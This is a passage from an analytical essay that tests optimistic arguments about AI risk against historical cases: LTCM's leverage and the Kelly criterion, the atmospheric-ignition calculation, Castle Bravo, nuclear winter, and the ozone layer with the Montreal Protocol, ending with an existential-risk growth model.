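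A fund that wrongly assumes its trades are independent can greatly underestimate its risk. Suppose it divides its money equally among 25 trades, each with a volatility of 10%. (Volatility is the standard deviation of yearly returns, a measure of how widely they vary.) If the trades are independent, gains on some usually offset losses on others, and the volatility of the whole portfolio is only 2%. If the correlation between every pair of trades is 0.5, the portfolio's volatility is 7.2%, more than three times what a manager who assumed independence would expect.

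LTCM had claimed that its fund was about as risky as investing in the S&P 500 without borrowing. If shares have a volatility of 18% a year, they move by about 5% in a typical month. The fund's 44% loss in August was more than eight times that size, which would essentially never happen if returns followed a bell curve. The fund was unlucky, but its estimate of risk must also have been badly wrong, and the partners had not knowingly accepted a gamble of that size.

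They also neglected the effect of their own trading. Past prices came from markets in which nobody held positions like LTCM's, so they were a poor guide to what would happen when the fund, its imitators and its lenders all wanted to sell. The fund's growth had made its data less relevant, which is a different problem from having too little data.

The firms that lent to LTCM could have limited the harm. GAO blamed them most for letting the fund grow so large, since they failed to apply their own lending standards. They often demanded no deposit to cover possible future losses, and few knew how much the fund had borrowed elsewhere. Business with hedge funds was profitable, competition for it was fierce, and the economy had done well for years. Regulators also described a "halo" effect, in which lenders relied on the partners' credentials instead of the usual credit analysis, treating brilliance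 as evidence of prudence. A few firms refused LTCM's terms. Regulators were little better informed than the lenders. A few days before the visit to Connecticut, Greenspan had told Congress that lenders strongly regulated hedge funds.

The leverage ratio was only part of the cause of LTCM's failure. In 1998 Goldman Sachs was leveraged 34 to 1 and Merrill Lynch 30 to 1, and both helped to rescue LTCM. Their assets were less volatile, and they had other income to cover losses in a bad month. The damage borrowing can do depends on how volatile the assets are and how accurately the borrower has judged that volatility.

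### How much to borrow

In *The Kelly Criterion in Blackjack, Sports Betting, and the Stock Market*, Thorp (1997) separates two problems that every gambler faces: finding favourable bets and deciding how much to stake on them. LTCM was good at finding favourable bets. John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Laboratories, worked out the well-known approximate answer to the staking problem for simple bets in 1956. According to the 2011 paper *Leverage efficiency*, Merton derived the version for investments in 1969, a quarter of a century before he became a partner in LTCM.

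The answer depends on the fact that gains and losses multiply. An investor who gains 10% and then loses 10% ends with 99% of the original money. With leverage of 5, the same movements become a gain of 50% and a loss of 50%, which leave 75%. The loss has risen from 1% to 25%, so five times the leverage has done 25 times the damage. In general the damage from volatility grows with the square of leverage, while the expected profit grows only in proportion to it. This gives

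excess growth ≈ L × edge − L² × variance / 2.

Here L is leverage, the edge is the expected yearly return on the assets minus the interest rate, and variance is the square of volatility. Excess growth is the long-run yearly growth of capital above that interest rate. It is highest when L equals the edge divided by the variance.

Suppose the true edge is 4% and volatility is 10%, so variance is 0.01. The best leverage, L, is 4, and excess growth is 16% minus 8%, or 8%. Now suppose other managers invest in the same assets and follow the same rule, but overestimate the edge.

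| Edge the manager believes in | Leverage chosen | Excess growth | Excess growth with L capped at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% (correct) | 4 | 8% | 3.5% |
| 8% | 8 | 0% | 3.5% |
| 12% | 12 | −24% | 3.5% |

A manager who thinks the edge is twice its true size takes twice the best leverage and gains nothing over leaving the money in a safe account. One who thinks it is three times its true size loses capital relative to the safe account at a continuously compounded rate of 24% a year, or about a fifth of it each year. All three managers have found a good investment, and without borrowing (L capped at 1) they would all have done equally well, despite their different estimates. The cap would, however, have reduced the growth of the manager who was right from 8% to 3.5%.

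Underestimating volatility, which is closer to what LTCM did, has the same effect. A manager who knows that the edge is 4% but believes volatility is 7% when it is actually 10% chooses leverage of about 8, and growth again falls to roughly zero. If he believes volatility is 5%, he chooses leverage of 16, and growth is −64%.

Leverage can raise the expected return while ruining the typical investor. Peters (2009), in *Optimal leverage from non-ergodicity*, distinguishes the average result across many investors from the growth that one investor experiences over time. In one example, leverage of 12 gives an expected excess return of 48% a year because a few very lucky investors pull up the average, but most investors lose nearly all their money in the long run. A manager who looks only at expected returns will therefore always want to borrow more. Peters also gives figures closer to an ordinary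 stock market, with an excess return of 5% and a volatility of 18%, for which the best leverage is only about 1.5.

The usual precaution is to borrow less than the formula recommends. *The Kelly Criterion And Utility Function Optimisation For Stochastic Binary Games*, a 2025 paper, suggests staking only a fraction of the recommended amount, since the gambler may have overestimated the edge. In the example, halving the leverage to L = 2 still gives excess growth of 6%, three-quarters of the maximum. A manager who believes the edge is 8% but takes half the recommended leverage ends up with exactly the right amount.

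The formula also assumes that prices move in small steps and that the investor can keep adjusting the position. LTCM could not adjust, and real prices sometimes jump. *Levy-stable scaling of risk and performance functionals*, a 2025 mathematics paper, shows that if there is any chance of a loss greater than 1/L in one step, the expected growth rate is minus infinity, because such a loss wipes out all the capital and leaves nothing to grow back. At 25 to 1, a sudden fall of more than 4% would be enough. The table therefore overstates how well managers who borrow heavily would do.

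### How far the comparison with AI goes

LTCM supports the premise that the same error does more harm as its reach grows. Without leverage, the partners' misjudgments would have been forgettable. Their example also weakens the optimists' claim that having a lot to lose makes people careful. Early in 1998 the 16 partners owned about a third of the fund, so few people in finance can have had a stronger reason to avoid its collapse. But their stake could make them cautious only about dangers they had recognised. They also had an incentive to take on more leverage, because it brought higher returns and higher fees while things went well.

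The arithmetic applies less exactly to AI. Leverage does damage in proportion to its square because each loss shrinks the capital the investor has left to recover with. If a tax office uses AI to send 50 times as many letters and the same share of them are wrong, it does about 50 times the harm, as in the model of harm from error, not 2,500 times. Harm might grow roughly with the square where mistakes use up something needed to correct them, such as public trust or experienced staff, but that would need evidence in each case.

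A more serious difference is that borrowed money only enlarges a position, whereas an AI system might also improve the manager's estimate of the edge. The benefit could be large, because the growth lost by misjudging the edge rises with the square of the error. The manager who believed in an edge of 8% was wrong by 4 percentage points and lost 8 points of growth. If better advice had halved the error, he would have chosen leverage of 6 and lost only 2 points.

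But LTCM also had some of the best financial models of its time, and these did supply information. The partners used them to find profitable trades for several years, and that success helped persuade the partners and their lenders that such large positions were safe. In Thorp's terms, the models were better for finding bets than for sizing them. Greenspan asked Congress afterwards whether financial modelling "can get too far ahead of human judgment". An AI adviser that is right in ordinary conditions and wrong in rare ones could mislead its users in the same way, since a long run of good advice is weak evidence that the adviser will be right in conditions that have not yet occurred.

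Lenders can also demand more collateral or refuse to renew a loan, a power with no close equivalent in most uses of AI. Because traders value their positions at market prices every day, losses come to light quickly. An AI company can suspend a customer's account, but it seldom has a daily measure of how much harm the customer's decisions are doing. LTCM's lenders failed to restrain the fund while it was growing, then acted too abruptly, with demands for collateral that helped push it towards default. A minister whose policy goes badly for a month faces no such demands and can continue it, which helps if the policy is sound but prolongs the harm if it isn't.

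LTCM does not support the premise about permanent harm. The rescue took a few days, and by the end of June 1999 the fund had gained 14.1% and returned $1 billion to the firms that had saved it. Without the rescue, its 17 largest counterparties might together have lost $3 billion to $5 billion, which regulators told GAO would not have bankrupted the major creditors. The Fed feared the less predictable effects of forced selling, which could stop some markets working and make it harder for uninvolved businesses to borrow. How likely this was remains uncertain, and the Congressional Research Service's *Systemic Risk And The Long-Term Capital Management Rescue* (1999) noted that economists disagreed even about whether such systemic risk exists.

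The rescue worked partly because the creditors were few enough to meet in one room and stood to lose more by refusing to help. Afterwards they tightened their terms and asked hedge funds for better information. The President's Working Group doubted that the improvement would last, because memories of painful lessons fade. Lehman Brothers, one of the 14 rescuers, went bankrupt in 2008 after borrowing heavily to invest in property.

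## Nuclear weapons and what their makers could foresee

The optimists' first premise was that knowing how to produce an effect overlaps heavily with knowing what the effect will be. Nuclear weapons are a very favorable test of that premise, because nobody discovers an atomic bomb by accident. Its designers have to work out in advance which nuclei will react and how much energy they will release, so they should foresee its dangers if the makers of any technology do.

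The makers of nuclear weapons foresaw some of their effects and missed others. Before the first test, physicists considered whether a bomb could set fire to the atmosphere and correctly concluded that it couldn't. In 1954 they misjudged both the size of a hydrogen bomb's explosion and where its fallout would land. For nearly forty years after the first test, almost nobody asked what the smoke from burning cities would do to the climate.

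### Igniting the atmosphere

In 1941 the physicist Enrico Fermi suggested to his colleague Edward Teller that a fission explosion, which splits heavy nuclei, might be hot enough to fuse the light nuclei of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023) describes how Teller, Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and a few others developed the idea at Berkeley in July 1942. That year Teller also raised the possibility that a bomb that could ignite deuterium might ignite the hydrogen in the sea or the nitrogen in the air. Arthur Compton, one of the leaders of the bomb project, was alarmed. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the view that it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to take such a chance.

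Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the calculation in Los Alamos report LA-602. A fire spreads only if each burning part gives its surroundings more heat than they lose, and the same is true of a nuclear reaction in air. The gain would come from reactions between nitrogen nuclei. The main loss would come from electrons, which take energy from the hot nuclei and radiate it away. Air is so transparent to this radiation that most of it escapes. The three physicists divided the losses by the gains and called the result the safety factor. The reaction could spread only if that number fell below 1.

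Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other, so the physicists deliberately overestimated the danger. They assumed that two nuclei reacted whenever they touched, that each reaction released the most energy that was plausible, and that all the energy stayed where it was released. For comparison, the measured chance of a neutron reacting with nitrogen was at most about a sixteenth of the chance they assumed for two nitrogen nuclei.

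Even so, losses exceeded gains at every temperature. Their only worry was that the safety factor shrank as the air got hotter, to about 1.6 at roughly 100 billion degrees. But a bomb would have to heat a ball of air some 57 metres in radius to that temperature, which would take the complete fission of more than a million kilograms of material. The first bomb contained about six kilograms of plutonium. In a larger ball of hot air, the radiation would also collide with electrons on its way out and carry off more energy.

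"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" concluded that no self-sustaining reaction was "likely" to start. It also called further work highly desirable because of "the complexity of the argument and the absence of satisfactory experimental foundations."

LA-602 dates from 1946, a year after the first nuclear test, code-named Trinity. Hackaday's *Why Nuclear Bombs Can't Set the World on Fire* (2023) dates a report by Teller and Konopinski to about six months before Trinity, which may be a reference to an earlier version or a mistake. The physicists had considered and dismissed the danger before the test, but they may not have written out the careful case until afterwards.

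### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands, in a test called Castle Bravo. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* gives the predicted yield as 6 to 7 megatons, and other accounts give figures from 4 to 8. (A megaton is the energy released by exploding a million tons of TNT.) The actual yield was 15 megatons, about 1,000 times that of the Hiroshima bomb.

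The fuel was a solid compound of lithium and deuterium. According to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*, 40% of the lithium was lithium-6, an isotope that produces tritium when a neutron hits it. Tritium, the heaviest form of hydrogen, fuses very readily with deuterium, and Konopinski had suggested at Berkeley in 1942 that it would make a better fuel. The designers neglected the other isotope, lithium-7. But the explosion's fast neutrons broke up lithium-7 too, producing a large amount of extra tritium, according to The National Interest's *America's Most Powerful Nuclear Weapon*.

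Radioactive debris reached inhabited atolls within hours. *Castle Bravo* (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013), an official history of the exposures, puts the number of overexposed islanders at about 665. The task force that ran the test had to evacuate Rongelap, Rongerik and Utirik. Fallout also covered a Japanese fishing boat, and one of its crew died. The public outcry contributed to the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, underwater and in space.

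Kunkle and Ristvet argue that the islanders would have suffered even if the lithium had reacted as the designers expected. A later test in the same series yielded 7 megatons, close to what the designers had predicted for Bravo, and its cloud was not much smaller than Bravo's. The size of Bravo's explosion was not a complete surprise either, because the designers had calculated 15 megatons as an upper limit and radioed the figure to the test's scientific staff eleven days beforehand. William Ogle, who commanded the scientific group, had insisted on keeping aircraft far enough away for an even larger explosion, which may have saved their crews. Kunkle worked at Los Alamos and Ristvet for the Defense Department, so they had some reason to be kind to the organisers. But their account is in one way harsher than the usual one, because they blame a bad decision about evacuation rather than a surprise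 in nuclear physics.

That decision went back to November 1952, when the United States tested its first full-scale hydrogen device, Mike. The organisers moved the nearest islanders onto a ship as a precaution. Mike yielded 10.4 megatons but left puzzlingly little fallout, apparently because most of the debris had dispersed in the upper atmosphere. The planners of the 1954 tests concluded that fears for distant islands had been unrealistic, and with budgets falling they made it policy to avoid evacuations. At the midnight briefing before Bravo, they specifically discussed Rongelap and expected no fallout to reach it. The winds stayed within the normal error of the forecast, but debris fell from the stratosphere much sooner than expected.

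In the model of harm from error, a principal who learned from practice could speed up without adding to the risk of ruin. But people can learn the wrong lesson from practice, as the organisers of the Mike test did. Because that one test proved harmless, they dropped the precaution that would have protected Rongelap, much as LTCM's lenders skipped their usual checks because the fund had done well for years.

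### Trusting a calculation

The Bravo prediction and the ignition calculation answered the same kind of question, namely which nuclei would react and how much energy they would release. If experts got one of them wrong, how far should anyone have trusted the other? Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, use Bravo as an example in a general argument about small risks. When a scientist calculates that the chance of a disaster is one in a billion, that is the chance only if the calculation is sound. The full probability is

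P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed).

Suppose there is a one in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in 1,000 chance of disaster if it is. The chance that the argument is flawed and disaster follows is then one in a million, a thousand times the scientist's figure. One in 1,000 is not a pessimistic guess for the chance of a flaw. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals. Many flawed papers are never retracted.

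The argument is strongest against the most confident claims. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, a physicist at the European laboratory CERN, spoke of a chance below 10<sup>−40</sup> that its particle collider would cause a black-hole disaster. That figure may be correct if the physics is right, but nobody reasons about physics reliably enough to be that confident.

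With the same illustrative figures, the Trinity test would have carried a one-in-a-million risk of killing the world's 2.3 billion people, or 2,300 expected deaths. The Second World War killed more than 20,000 people on an average day. Someone who expected the bomb to shorten the war by one day could therefore accept the risk, unless they also counted the generations who would never be born. Ord and colleagues suspect those generations may be the greatest part of the loss. Physics can't settle whether to count them, and hardly any of the people at risk knew there was a choice to make.

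Critics reply that because no reasoning is infallible, the argument could forbid almost anything, including dropping a pencil, if the imagined outcome were terrible enough. *Big Bang, Low Bar*, a 2023 paper on AI risk, discusses the same worry under the name "Pascal's mugging". Ord and colleagues answer that nobody can describe how a falling pencil would destroy the world, so not dropping it is just as likely to do so. Their answer doesn't apply to the fear of igniting the atmosphere, because Teller had described a mechanism for it.

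A more practical reply is that people can check a calculation in several ways. If two independent arguments each have a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. LA-602 contained three arguments of roughly this kind: energy losses exceeded gains, no bomb could heat enough air, and collisions with electrons would drain energy from a larger fire. These arguments were not fully independent, though, because the same three men built them on the same physics.

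A safety argument can also be flawed without the danger being real. Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York ran a particle collider for five years on a safety case that relied partly on the Earth's survival so far. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom then pointed out that if the Earth had been destroyed, nobody would be here to observe it. After correcting for this, they put the risk below one in a trillion per year.

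The Bravo test is weaker evidence against the ignition calculation than it looks. The explosion was more than twice as large as predicted, and a safety factor of 1.6 seems too small to cover an error of that size. But the physicists arrived at that factor after deliberately overstating the reaction rate, and it applied only at a temperature no bomb could produce in enough air. The Bravo prediction, by contrast, was a best estimate. When the designers calculated an upper limit, it was about right. A deliberate upper limit guards against an unknown reaction rate, though it may still fail if the calculation omits a process altogether.

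### Smoke from burning cities

The third hazard lay largely outside nuclear physics. A bomb exploding over a city would start fires across a wide area, and these might merge into a firestorm that carried soot high into the air. Rain soon removes soot from the lower atmosphere, but the stratosphere has no rain and little vertical mixing, so soot can remain there for years. It absorbs sunlight, which warms the surrounding air and lifts the soot higher, while the ground below becomes darker and colder. Harvests could then fail in countries that took no part in the war.

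Paul Crutzen and John Birks drew attention in 1982 to the smoke that fires would produce in a nuclear war. In 1983, a group that included the astronomer Carl Sagan published the first model of how that smoke would affect the climate, and called the effect nuclear winter. The leaders who handled the Cuban Missile Crisis in 1962 did not know of this danger. By 1983, the American arsenal was well past its 1967 peak of about 31,000 warheads, and the world total was approaching its 1986 peak of about 70,000.

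One reason for the delay is that governments tested bombs over deserts, coral and open sea, where there were no cities to burn, so no test could have revealed the effect of smoke on the climate. Military planners also had little reason to study this, because smoke over distant farmland doesn't help to destroy a target. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, writes that the US Defense Department has limited its assessments to immediate effects such as blast and local fallout. The scientists best equipped to notice the problem studied volcanoes, air pollution and other planets. Sagan's group drew on research into dust storms on Mars, which a spacecraft had observed in 1971.

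Even so, somebody could have asked the question much earlier. Scientists had watched dust from the Krakatoa eruption of 1883 circle the Earth, and bombing had caused firestorms in Hamburg, Dresden and Hiroshima. In 1952 an Air Force major, Norair Lulejian, and an astronomer investigated whether hydrogen bombs could cool the planet. According to Kunkle and Ristvet, the study considered fine particles lofted by the heat of the explosion and found no appreciable risk. Kunkle and Ristvet call this the first description of nuclear winter, which overstates it. The study came close, but the later theory depends on smoke from fires. Those fires can emit many times more material than the mushroom cloud contains, according to the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025).

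The National Academies' study, which Congress ordered in 2021, is the most thorough recent review. Its committee proposed four scenarios for future modelling, from a single detonation to a war with 2,000 warheads, but ran no models of its own and was not asked to consider fallout. It found that many earlier studies had assumed wars far larger than today's arsenals would allow. It also found large gaps in what scientists know about fires in modern cities, including how much there is to burn, how rubble burns and how high the smoke would rise. These uncertainties accumulate at each step from explosion to famine. The committee asked government agencies to organise systematic comparisons between models, as climate scientists do for global warming.

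Scientists largely agree that a great deal of soot in the stratosphere would cool the Earth. They disagree about how much would get there, and a rough formula shows how far apart reasonable people can end up:

soot in the stratosphere = material burned × share that becomes soot × share that rises high enough.

As an invented example, suppose one team estimates that a war would burn 200 million tonnes of material, that 2% of it would become soot and that 80% of the soot would reach the stratosphere. That makes 3.2 million tonnes of soot in the stratosphere. A second team estimates 100 million tonnes, 1% and 10%, which makes 0.1 million. The teams disagree modestly about fuel and emissions and more about how high the soot would rise, and together these disagreements make their results differ by a factor of 32.

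Ross says that university scientists generally expect severe cooling, while scientists at the American weapons laboratories generally doubt it. He argues that the laboratories benefit from an aggressive nuclear policy, and complains that they don't collaborate with outside researchers. Those are good reasons for independent scrutiny, but they don't show whose estimate of the soot is right. Ross also says neither side has been politically neutral.

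Schiff, in *Nuclear Winter Update*, a personal newsletter, cites satellite data showing that smoke from Canadian forest fires in 2017 lifted itself higher after reaching the stratosphere. This supports one step in the disputed theory of nuclear winter, though smoke from burning cities may behave differently. A United Nations panel is due to publish its own assessment in 2027.

Teller took part in both debates. In the 1940s he and his colleagues dealt with uncertainty by assuming the worst and checking whether the bomb was still safe. In the 1980s he treated uncertainty about nuclear winter as a reason not to draw conclusions from the theory. His later position put the burden of proof on those who saw a danger, though it does not strictly contradict the earlier one, because the smoke problem is much harder to bound.

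### Hazards that people looked for and hazards they missed

The makers of nuclear weapons looked for more hazards than their critics might expect. Two years after Hiroshima, Reines (1947), in *Radioactive Pollution of the Earth's Atmosphere*, was already estimating how many bombs it would take to contaminate the air. Before the Mike test, specialists met in Chicago to discuss whether the explosion could cause an undersea landslide and a tsunami. Later a naval officer speculated that hydrogen bombs might trigger typhoons, and the task force studied the weather during the 1954 tests to find out. (They didn't.)

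| Hazard | When scientists studied it | Their answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignition of the atmosphere | From 1942, before any test | It could not spread | No ignition |
| Tsunami from the Mike test | September 1952, before the test | Very unlikely | No tsunami |
| Cooling by bomb dust | Autumn 1952 | No appreciable risk | No perceptible cooling after Mike |
| Bravo fallout on Rongelap | Up to the night before the test | None should arrive | Islanders overexposed |
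| Cooling by smoke from cities | Early 1980s, decades after deployment | Severe, but the degree is disputed | Unknown |

The first three rows support the optimists. Fallout partly supports them, because the experts knew about the hazard and had protected people from it before the Mike test. But in 1954 the experts overestimated how much one reassuring result had proved.

The failure to foresee the effects of smoke is stronger evidence against the optimists. The early questions were mostly about what an explosion would do during a test, and the people asking them were often within range of its effects. The smoke would appear only in a war, and predicting it required sciences that the bomb's designers didn't need. Technical progress in computers, spacecraft and atmospheric research eventually supplied the missing knowledge, but only 38 years after the bombing of Hiroshima. The world avoided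 nuclear war in the meantime for other reasons, possibly including luck.

It is also unclear how much restraint the discovery of nuclear winter produced. Sagan argued that a country that launched a successful first strike might ruin its own harvests, so even a ruthless government had a selfish reason to hold back. The number of warheads in the world has since fallen to about 12,000, but Ross attributes the reduced danger of a large war after the 1980s to the end of the Cold War, the collapse of the Soviet Union and arms treaties. Nuclear states are now modernising or expanding their arsenals, even though the possibility of nuclear winter is public knowledge.

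An AI system could make calculations like LA-602 easier and give people many more ways to check them. It might also have connected Lulejian's dust to the smoke of Hamburg, since it need not be limited to one scientific discipline. But its users would still have to ask it to look beyond the planned test, and then decide what to do with an uncertain answer. The planners of Bravo did not evacuate the islanders, even though they had a correct upper limit for the explosion and the example of an earlier evacuation.

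## Ozone-destroying chemicals and the case that progress pays for safety

The optimists' best historical example is the protection of the ozone layer, which sits in the stratosphere and absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. In 1974 two chemists calculated that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), a group of common industrial gases, would destroy ozone there. Governments agreed to restrict the gases in 1987, and the layer is slowly recovering. A theory by the economists Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell suggests that this was more than luck, because societies become more willing to pay for safety as they grow richer.

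### From refrigerators to the ozone hole

Chemists working for General Motors developed CFCs around 1930 to make refrigerators safer. Earlier refrigerants were poisonous or flammable, and leaks had killed people in their homes. CFCs did not burn, were not poisonous in normal use, and reacted with almost nothing. The inventors had thought carefully about danger to people near the machine, but not about danger farther away.

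NASA's *Ozone Hole Reaches Its 2026 Maximum* (2026) explains that CFCs are so stable that they circulate in the lower atmosphere for decades. Nobody knew how much had accumulated until the British scientist James Lovelock built a detector sensitive enough to measure it. On a voyage to the Antarctic and back in 1971 and 1972, he found CFCs in the air of both hemispheres, in amounts suggesting that most of what industry had released was still there. He reported in 1973 that the CFCs posed no conceivable hazard.

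Sherwood Rowland, a chemist at the University of California, Irvine, wanted to know what eventually happened to the gases, and worked on the question with Mario Molina. They concluded that CFCs drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks off chlorine atoms. Each chlorine atom then destroys ozone in a two-step cycle:

Cl + O<sub>3</sub> → ClO + O<sub>2</sub>

ClO + O → Cl + O<sub>2</sub>

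In the first step, the chlorine takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule. In the second, a loose oxygen atom frees the chlorine to react with more ozone. One chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules before it forms a more stable compound, so even a very rare gas can do a lot of damage. In *Nobel Lecture in Chemistry*, Rowland (1995) recalled sending a draft of the paper to Paul Crutzen in Stockholm, who invited him to lecture on it. Crutzen had already described a similar cycle involving nitrogen oxides, and he later helped start research on nuclear winter.

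The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, but manufacturers disputed the theory that CFCs destroy ozone, and by the early 1980s models predicted an eventual ozone loss of only a few per cent. In 1985, scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over their station was thinning sharply every spring. Ozone is measured in Dobson units, and 100 units would make a layer one millimetre thick at ground level. Before 1979, scientists had never observed less than 220 units. According to NASA, the lowest reading over the Antarctic fell from 194 units in 1979 to 124 in 1985 and 73 in 1994.

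Nobody had predicted this hole. Molina and Rowland were right that chlorine would destroy ozone, but they expected a gradual loss, mostly high in the stratosphere. The worst damage occurred over Antarctica, where a ring of wind traps very cold air in winter and clouds form in it. Reactions on the cloud particles convert stable chlorine compounds into forms that sunlight splits in spring, releasing chlorine that destroys ozone.

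Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, before scientists had settled what caused the ozone hole. The treaty initially required countries only to halve their use of the main CFCs, but later amendments phased them out.

### Lags and recovery

| From | To | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction of CFCs, about 1930 | Chlorine mechanism, 1974 | 44 |
| Chlorine mechanism, 1974 | Montreal Protocol, 1987 | 13 |
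| Report of the ozone hole, 1985 | Montreal Protocol, 1987 | 2 |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Expected Antarctic recovery, 2066 or later | 79 or more |

Most of the delay before the treaty occurred because people didn't know the gases were harmful. The optimists can fairly say that technical progress revealed the danger, since Rowland and Molina relied on Lovelock's detector and on laboratory measurements that nobody could have made in 1930. But nobody had the job of finding out where the gases went, and Lovelock, who first measured them in the atmosphere, saw no danger.

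Recovery is slow because CFCs stay in the air for so long. The World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* cites the official 2022 assessment. If current policies continue, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. NASA now puts the Antarctic date in the 2070s. The full version of the next assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

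The size of the ozone hole in any one year is a poor guide to progress. The 2025 hole was one of the smallest in recent decades, according to WMO (2026), while the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026) blamed unusually strong polar winds for the 2026 hole, and quoted an estimate that it would have been about 3.5 million square kilometres larger if ozone-destroying chemicals had still been at their 2000 peak.

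An exemption in the treaty threatens recovery. Factories may still use ozone-destroying chemicals as feedstocks, the raw materials for making other chemicals, because governments assumed that only 0.5% would escape. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that they found about 3.6% escapes, and that feedstock use, which experts had expected to decline, rose by 163% between 2000 and 2024. At current rates this would delay recovery at middle latitudes by about seven years. The people who wrote the exemption misjudged a chemical hazard while repairing an earlier misjudgment, but this time other scientists were monitoring the air and could catch the error.

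### The world avoided

In *What would have happened to the ozone layer*, Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009) simulated an atmosphere in which emissions of ozone-destroying chemicals kept growing by 3% a year after 1974, reaching almost 15 times their 1974 level by 2065. In the simulation, the world loses 17% of its 1980 ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065, and the ozone holes over the poles last all year. By 2060, skin-burning ultraviolet light more than doubles during summer in the northern middle latitudes.

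These figures overstate what the treaty achieved, because they are based on the assumption that nobody would have responded to the damage for ninety years. Without a treaty, some governments would surely have acted once skin cancers multiplied, but they might have acted very late. In the simulation, ozone in the lower stratosphere over the tropics stays about the same until 2053, then almost disappears within five years, once the air there is cold enough for the reactions that cause the Antarctic hole. A tropical government that waited for local evidence would have had decades of reassuring measurements, and by the time the loss appeared, the atmosphere would have held enough chlorine to do harm for generations.

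### Why the treaty worked

Replacing CFCs was fairly easy. A few large companies made most of them, and DuPont alone made about a quarter. DuPont opposed regulation for years, but in 1988 it promised to stop production, and it could expect to sell the substitutes. Exxon, whose scientists were forecasting global warming by then, had no such substitute for oil. American officials also estimated that controls would benefit the United States even if no other country adopted them. The sacrifice was small, so the treaty was a weak test of whether rich societies will make sacrifices for safety.

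The damage was also slow and easy to measure, so governments could begin with modest cuts and see how ozone responded. According to The New Indian Express' *Climate action whose time is here*, Mostafa Tolba, the former head of the UN Environment Programme, explained the treaty's success by calling it a "start and strengthen" agreement, in which limited cuts gave governments the confidence to adopt stricter ones. Some of the substitutes, the hydrofluorocarbons, turned out to warm the climate, and governments added them to the treaty in 2016.

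Wealth also helped, because richer countries pay into a fund that helps poorer ones comply. In November 2026 the parties agreed on $695 million for the fund over the next three years, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty. At the same meeting they failed to agree on arrangements for new monitoring stations, even though everyone acknowledged the network had gaps. Still, the parties have phased out 99.5% of ozone-destroying substances. Richard Stolarski, one of the first scientists to study the problem and a co-author of the simulation, told NASA Earth Observatory that he "didn't think that the Montreal Protocol would work as well as it has".

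A few companies train the most capable AI systems, just as a few companies made CFCs, but the harm from AI customers' bad decisions is much harder to measure.

Crutzen (1995), in his Nobel lecture *My Life with O3, NOx and Other YZOxs*, pointed out that industry could have developed similar compounds based on bromine, which destroys ozone far more efficiently than chlorine. He thought the world would then have faced a catastrophic ozone hole everywhere and in every season during the 1970s, probably before chemists knew enough to identify the cause. He concluded that humanity had been extremely lucky.

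Rough arithmetic supports him. Atom for atom, bromine is about 60 times as destructive as chlorine. If use grows by 10% a year, a gas 60 times as destructive reaches any given level of damage about 43 years earlier, because 1.1<sup>43</sup> is about 60. That is almost as long as the 44 years it took to discover what CFCs did. The inventors in 1930 knew nothing about either cycle, so we cannot credit their judgment for the difference.

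### Existential Risk and Growth

The economic version of the optimists' argument does not depend on one lucky case. In a paper he first wrote as a student, Aschenbrenner suggested that humanity may be living through a "time of perils", in which people have the technology to destroy themselves but are not yet rich enough to want to spend much on safety. Faster growth would raise the risk for a while but shorten the dangerous period. He later rewrote the paper with Trammell, and they have revised it several times.

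The model's central quantity is the hazard rate, the yearly chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone or permanently ruins human welfare. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which adapts the model to AI, gives a recent version of the formula:

hazard = k × C<sup>ε</sup> × x<sup>β</sup>

Here C is consumption and x is the share of output that people consume. They use the rest, 1 − x, to reduce the hazard. The constant k sets the overall level of the hazard, ε measures how fast it grows with consumption, and β measures how effectively the output set aside reduces it. If a society becomes richer without setting anything aside, x stays at 1 and the hazard keeps rising.

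Aschenbrenner and Trammell (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, give two reasons why a richer society would give up more. Extra consumption matters less to people who already have plenty, and the future they would lose is worth more. The argument can be made exact. With technology fixed, a 1% cut in consumption lowers the hazard by about (ε + β)%. A sensible planner keeps cutting until the last 1% costs as much in present welfare as it saves in expected future welfare. At that point

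hazard = C × u′(C) / ((ε + β) × V),

where u′(C) is the value of one more unit of consumption and V is the value of the future. The hazard therefore falls as people consume more, provided that u′(C) falls faster than C rises. In other words, doubling consumption must more than halve the value of an extra dollar. Many economists think it does, though estimates vary.

As an invented example, let k be 0.1%, ε be 1 and β be 4. Suppose doubling consumption cuts the value of an extra dollar to a quarter of what it was, V is constant, and output is 1 when safety spending first becomes worthwhile.

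| Output | Share spent on safety | Consumption | Yearly risk | Yearly risk with no safety spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 0.5 | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| 1 | 0% | 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 8 | 50% | 4 | 0.025% | 0.8% |
| 64 | 75% | 16 | 0.006% | 6.4% |

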